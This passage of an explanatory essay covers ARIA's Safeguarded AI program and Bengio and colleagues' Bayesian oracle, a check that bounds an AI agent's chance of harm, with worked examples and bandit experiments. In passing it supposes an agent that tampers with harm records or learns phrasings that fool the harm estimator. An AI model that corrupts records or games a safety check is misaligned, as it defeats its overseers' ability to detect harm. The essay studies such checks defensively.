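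ARIA has since redirected the program. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the program was going to pay a team to develop. ARIA canceled that part and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. The program runs until the end of 2027.

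The revised plan keeps both kinds of uncertainty, but its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness. Such a proof guarantees that the software handles every possible input correctly, so it covers the worst case without using probabilities. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce proofs at scale, but it would show little about how well imprecise models describe a power grid or an epidemic.

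### The Bayesian oracle and its bound

Bengio and colleagues also use a world model, a specification and a verifier, but their world model is a Bayesian posterior over complete theories. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the designer's accepted risk that the whole guarantee fails.

The first step is to show that evidence is unlikely to discredit the truth. After data x, the posterior probability of the true theory is

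w × (probability of x under the true theory) / (probability of x under the whole mixture).

The reciprocal of this fraction is the capital of a Skeptic who uses the mixture to bet against the true theory. By Ville's inequality, this capital has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × w.

The check now ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so if α is smaller than δ × w, the check keeps the true theory. This gives the main bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

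true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept.

The bound holds even if the data are not independent and the agent's choices affect them. But it assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior probability above zero, that every theory gives a probability of harm, and that the check can compute the posterior exactly.

In the example, model C has a posterior of 0.01 and the three models' posteriors sum to 1, so the check keeps C only if α is 0.01 or less. If each model began with a prior of 1/3, α must be below 0.0167 for a 5% risk of failure. The designer could then choose 0.015, which drops C and allows the action. For a 1% risk, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps C and blocks the action.

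If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule needs no cutoff. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory and uses the theory with the highest product. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.005, so the rule uses C and blocks the action. With enough data, the chosen theory provably won't understate the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

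### How much caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem in which an agent chose among ten arms up to 25 times per episode. Each arm's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten bits, which gave 1,024 possible theories, all with equal priors. A reward above a certain threshold set off an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety.

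When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. When α was close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, the agent did about as well as the Bayesian average, sometimes better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. The theorem gives no guarantee at these middle values. With a prior of 1/1,024, it guarantees nothing for α above 1/1,024, and limiting the risk of failure to 5% requires α below about 0.00005.

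The estimated risk exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when α was large, this was mainly true of the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

Even a check that knew the true theory let the agent die often when it allowed up to a 10% chance of harm per action, because 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Similarly, a hundred actions at the 2% limit in the three-model example would give an 87% chance of at least one disaster. A designer therefore has to limit the total risk, which requires an even stricter limit for each action.

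Worst-case rules will always block some harmless actions, because at least one theory that fits the data will usually predict that a harmless action causes harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior.

### Who chooses the models and the cutoff?

The right α depends on the prior probability of the truth, which nobody knows. Under Solomonoff's universal prior, a true theory with a 100-bit description has a weight of about 2^−100. Keeping the risk of failure to 5% then requires an α below about 4 × 10^−32, and the check would have to include almost every theory that the data don't contradict outright. A designer who picks a more practical cutoff is in effect assuming that the truth has a short description.

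Philosophers have found similar trouble with cutoffs for credal sets. *Ambiguity, Coherence, and Performance* (2025) compares Alpha Cut, a cutoff rule for updating, with other rules and concludes that there are more promising alternatives. The Bayesian oracle's rule at least lets a theory return if later evidence favors it, because the rule drops the theory only from the current decision.

The cutoff rule is better than averaging in one important case. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts only that someone will *record* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theories. An agent could then find an action that causes harm while corrupting the record. An average gives the first theory only part of the weight, but a check with a small enough α keeps both theories and uses the one that predicts more harm. If tampering with the records also counts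 as harm under the true theory, the check could block the first attempt.

Safeguarded AI leaves more of these choices to people. Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The program is therefore funding tools that expose hidden assumptions and warn when observations contradict the model. It also funds research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, since no theory of probability supplies the 2% in the example and someone has to choose it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) would have agents do more of the work by learning a predictive model and building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze.

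None of this protects against a possibility that every model leaves out. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. Their approach would then no longer need one theory that describes the whole world correctly, and it would be much closer to Kosoy's.

### Do trained networks reason this way?

Training a neural network to perform well does not require it to have an explicit prior or to follow a rule such as maximin. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn roughly as an agent with a practical universal prior would. Whether they do is a low-priority question in the agenda, because many others study it and an answer could speed up AI development.

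Some evidence supports the idea in simple settings. Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarizes tests by the computer scientist Vishal Misra in which transformers matched the known Bayesian answers to controlled problems to within about 0.001 bits. If that figure is the average excess log loss, a network would lose about one bit more than an exact Bayesian over a thousand predictions. Misra also argues that language models update in a Bayesian way during a conversation but keep nothing afterwards, because their weights are fixed after training. A safety check built on such a model would need some other way to carry its posterior from one case to the next.

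A good match on problems with known answers doesn't show that a model weighs real-world hypotheses correctly, and other evidence is less encouraging. In Hu and Su's experiment, seeing other models' wrong answers changed the models' confidence enough to make their prediction sets much less reliable.

Small errors could reverse the decision in the three-model example. If model C's posterior were 3.7% instead of 1%, with A and B still in the same proportion, the Bayesian average would rise above the 2% limit. A network that estimates C's probability to within three percentage points would be accurate enough for most purposes, but could still lead to the wrong decision here. An agent that proposes actions might also learn which descriptions of a dangerous action produce a low estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and have no solution yet.

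Safeguarded AI depends less on how well the network reasons, because a network that reasons badly may fail to find a proof, but a sound checker will reject any invalid proof it produces. Dalrymple's original plan included training models to reason coherently about the world model, but ARIA canceled that part. The program now relies on AI companies to produce models that do this well enough, and Ammann's list of the program's open questions includes how steerable such models will remain through 2030.
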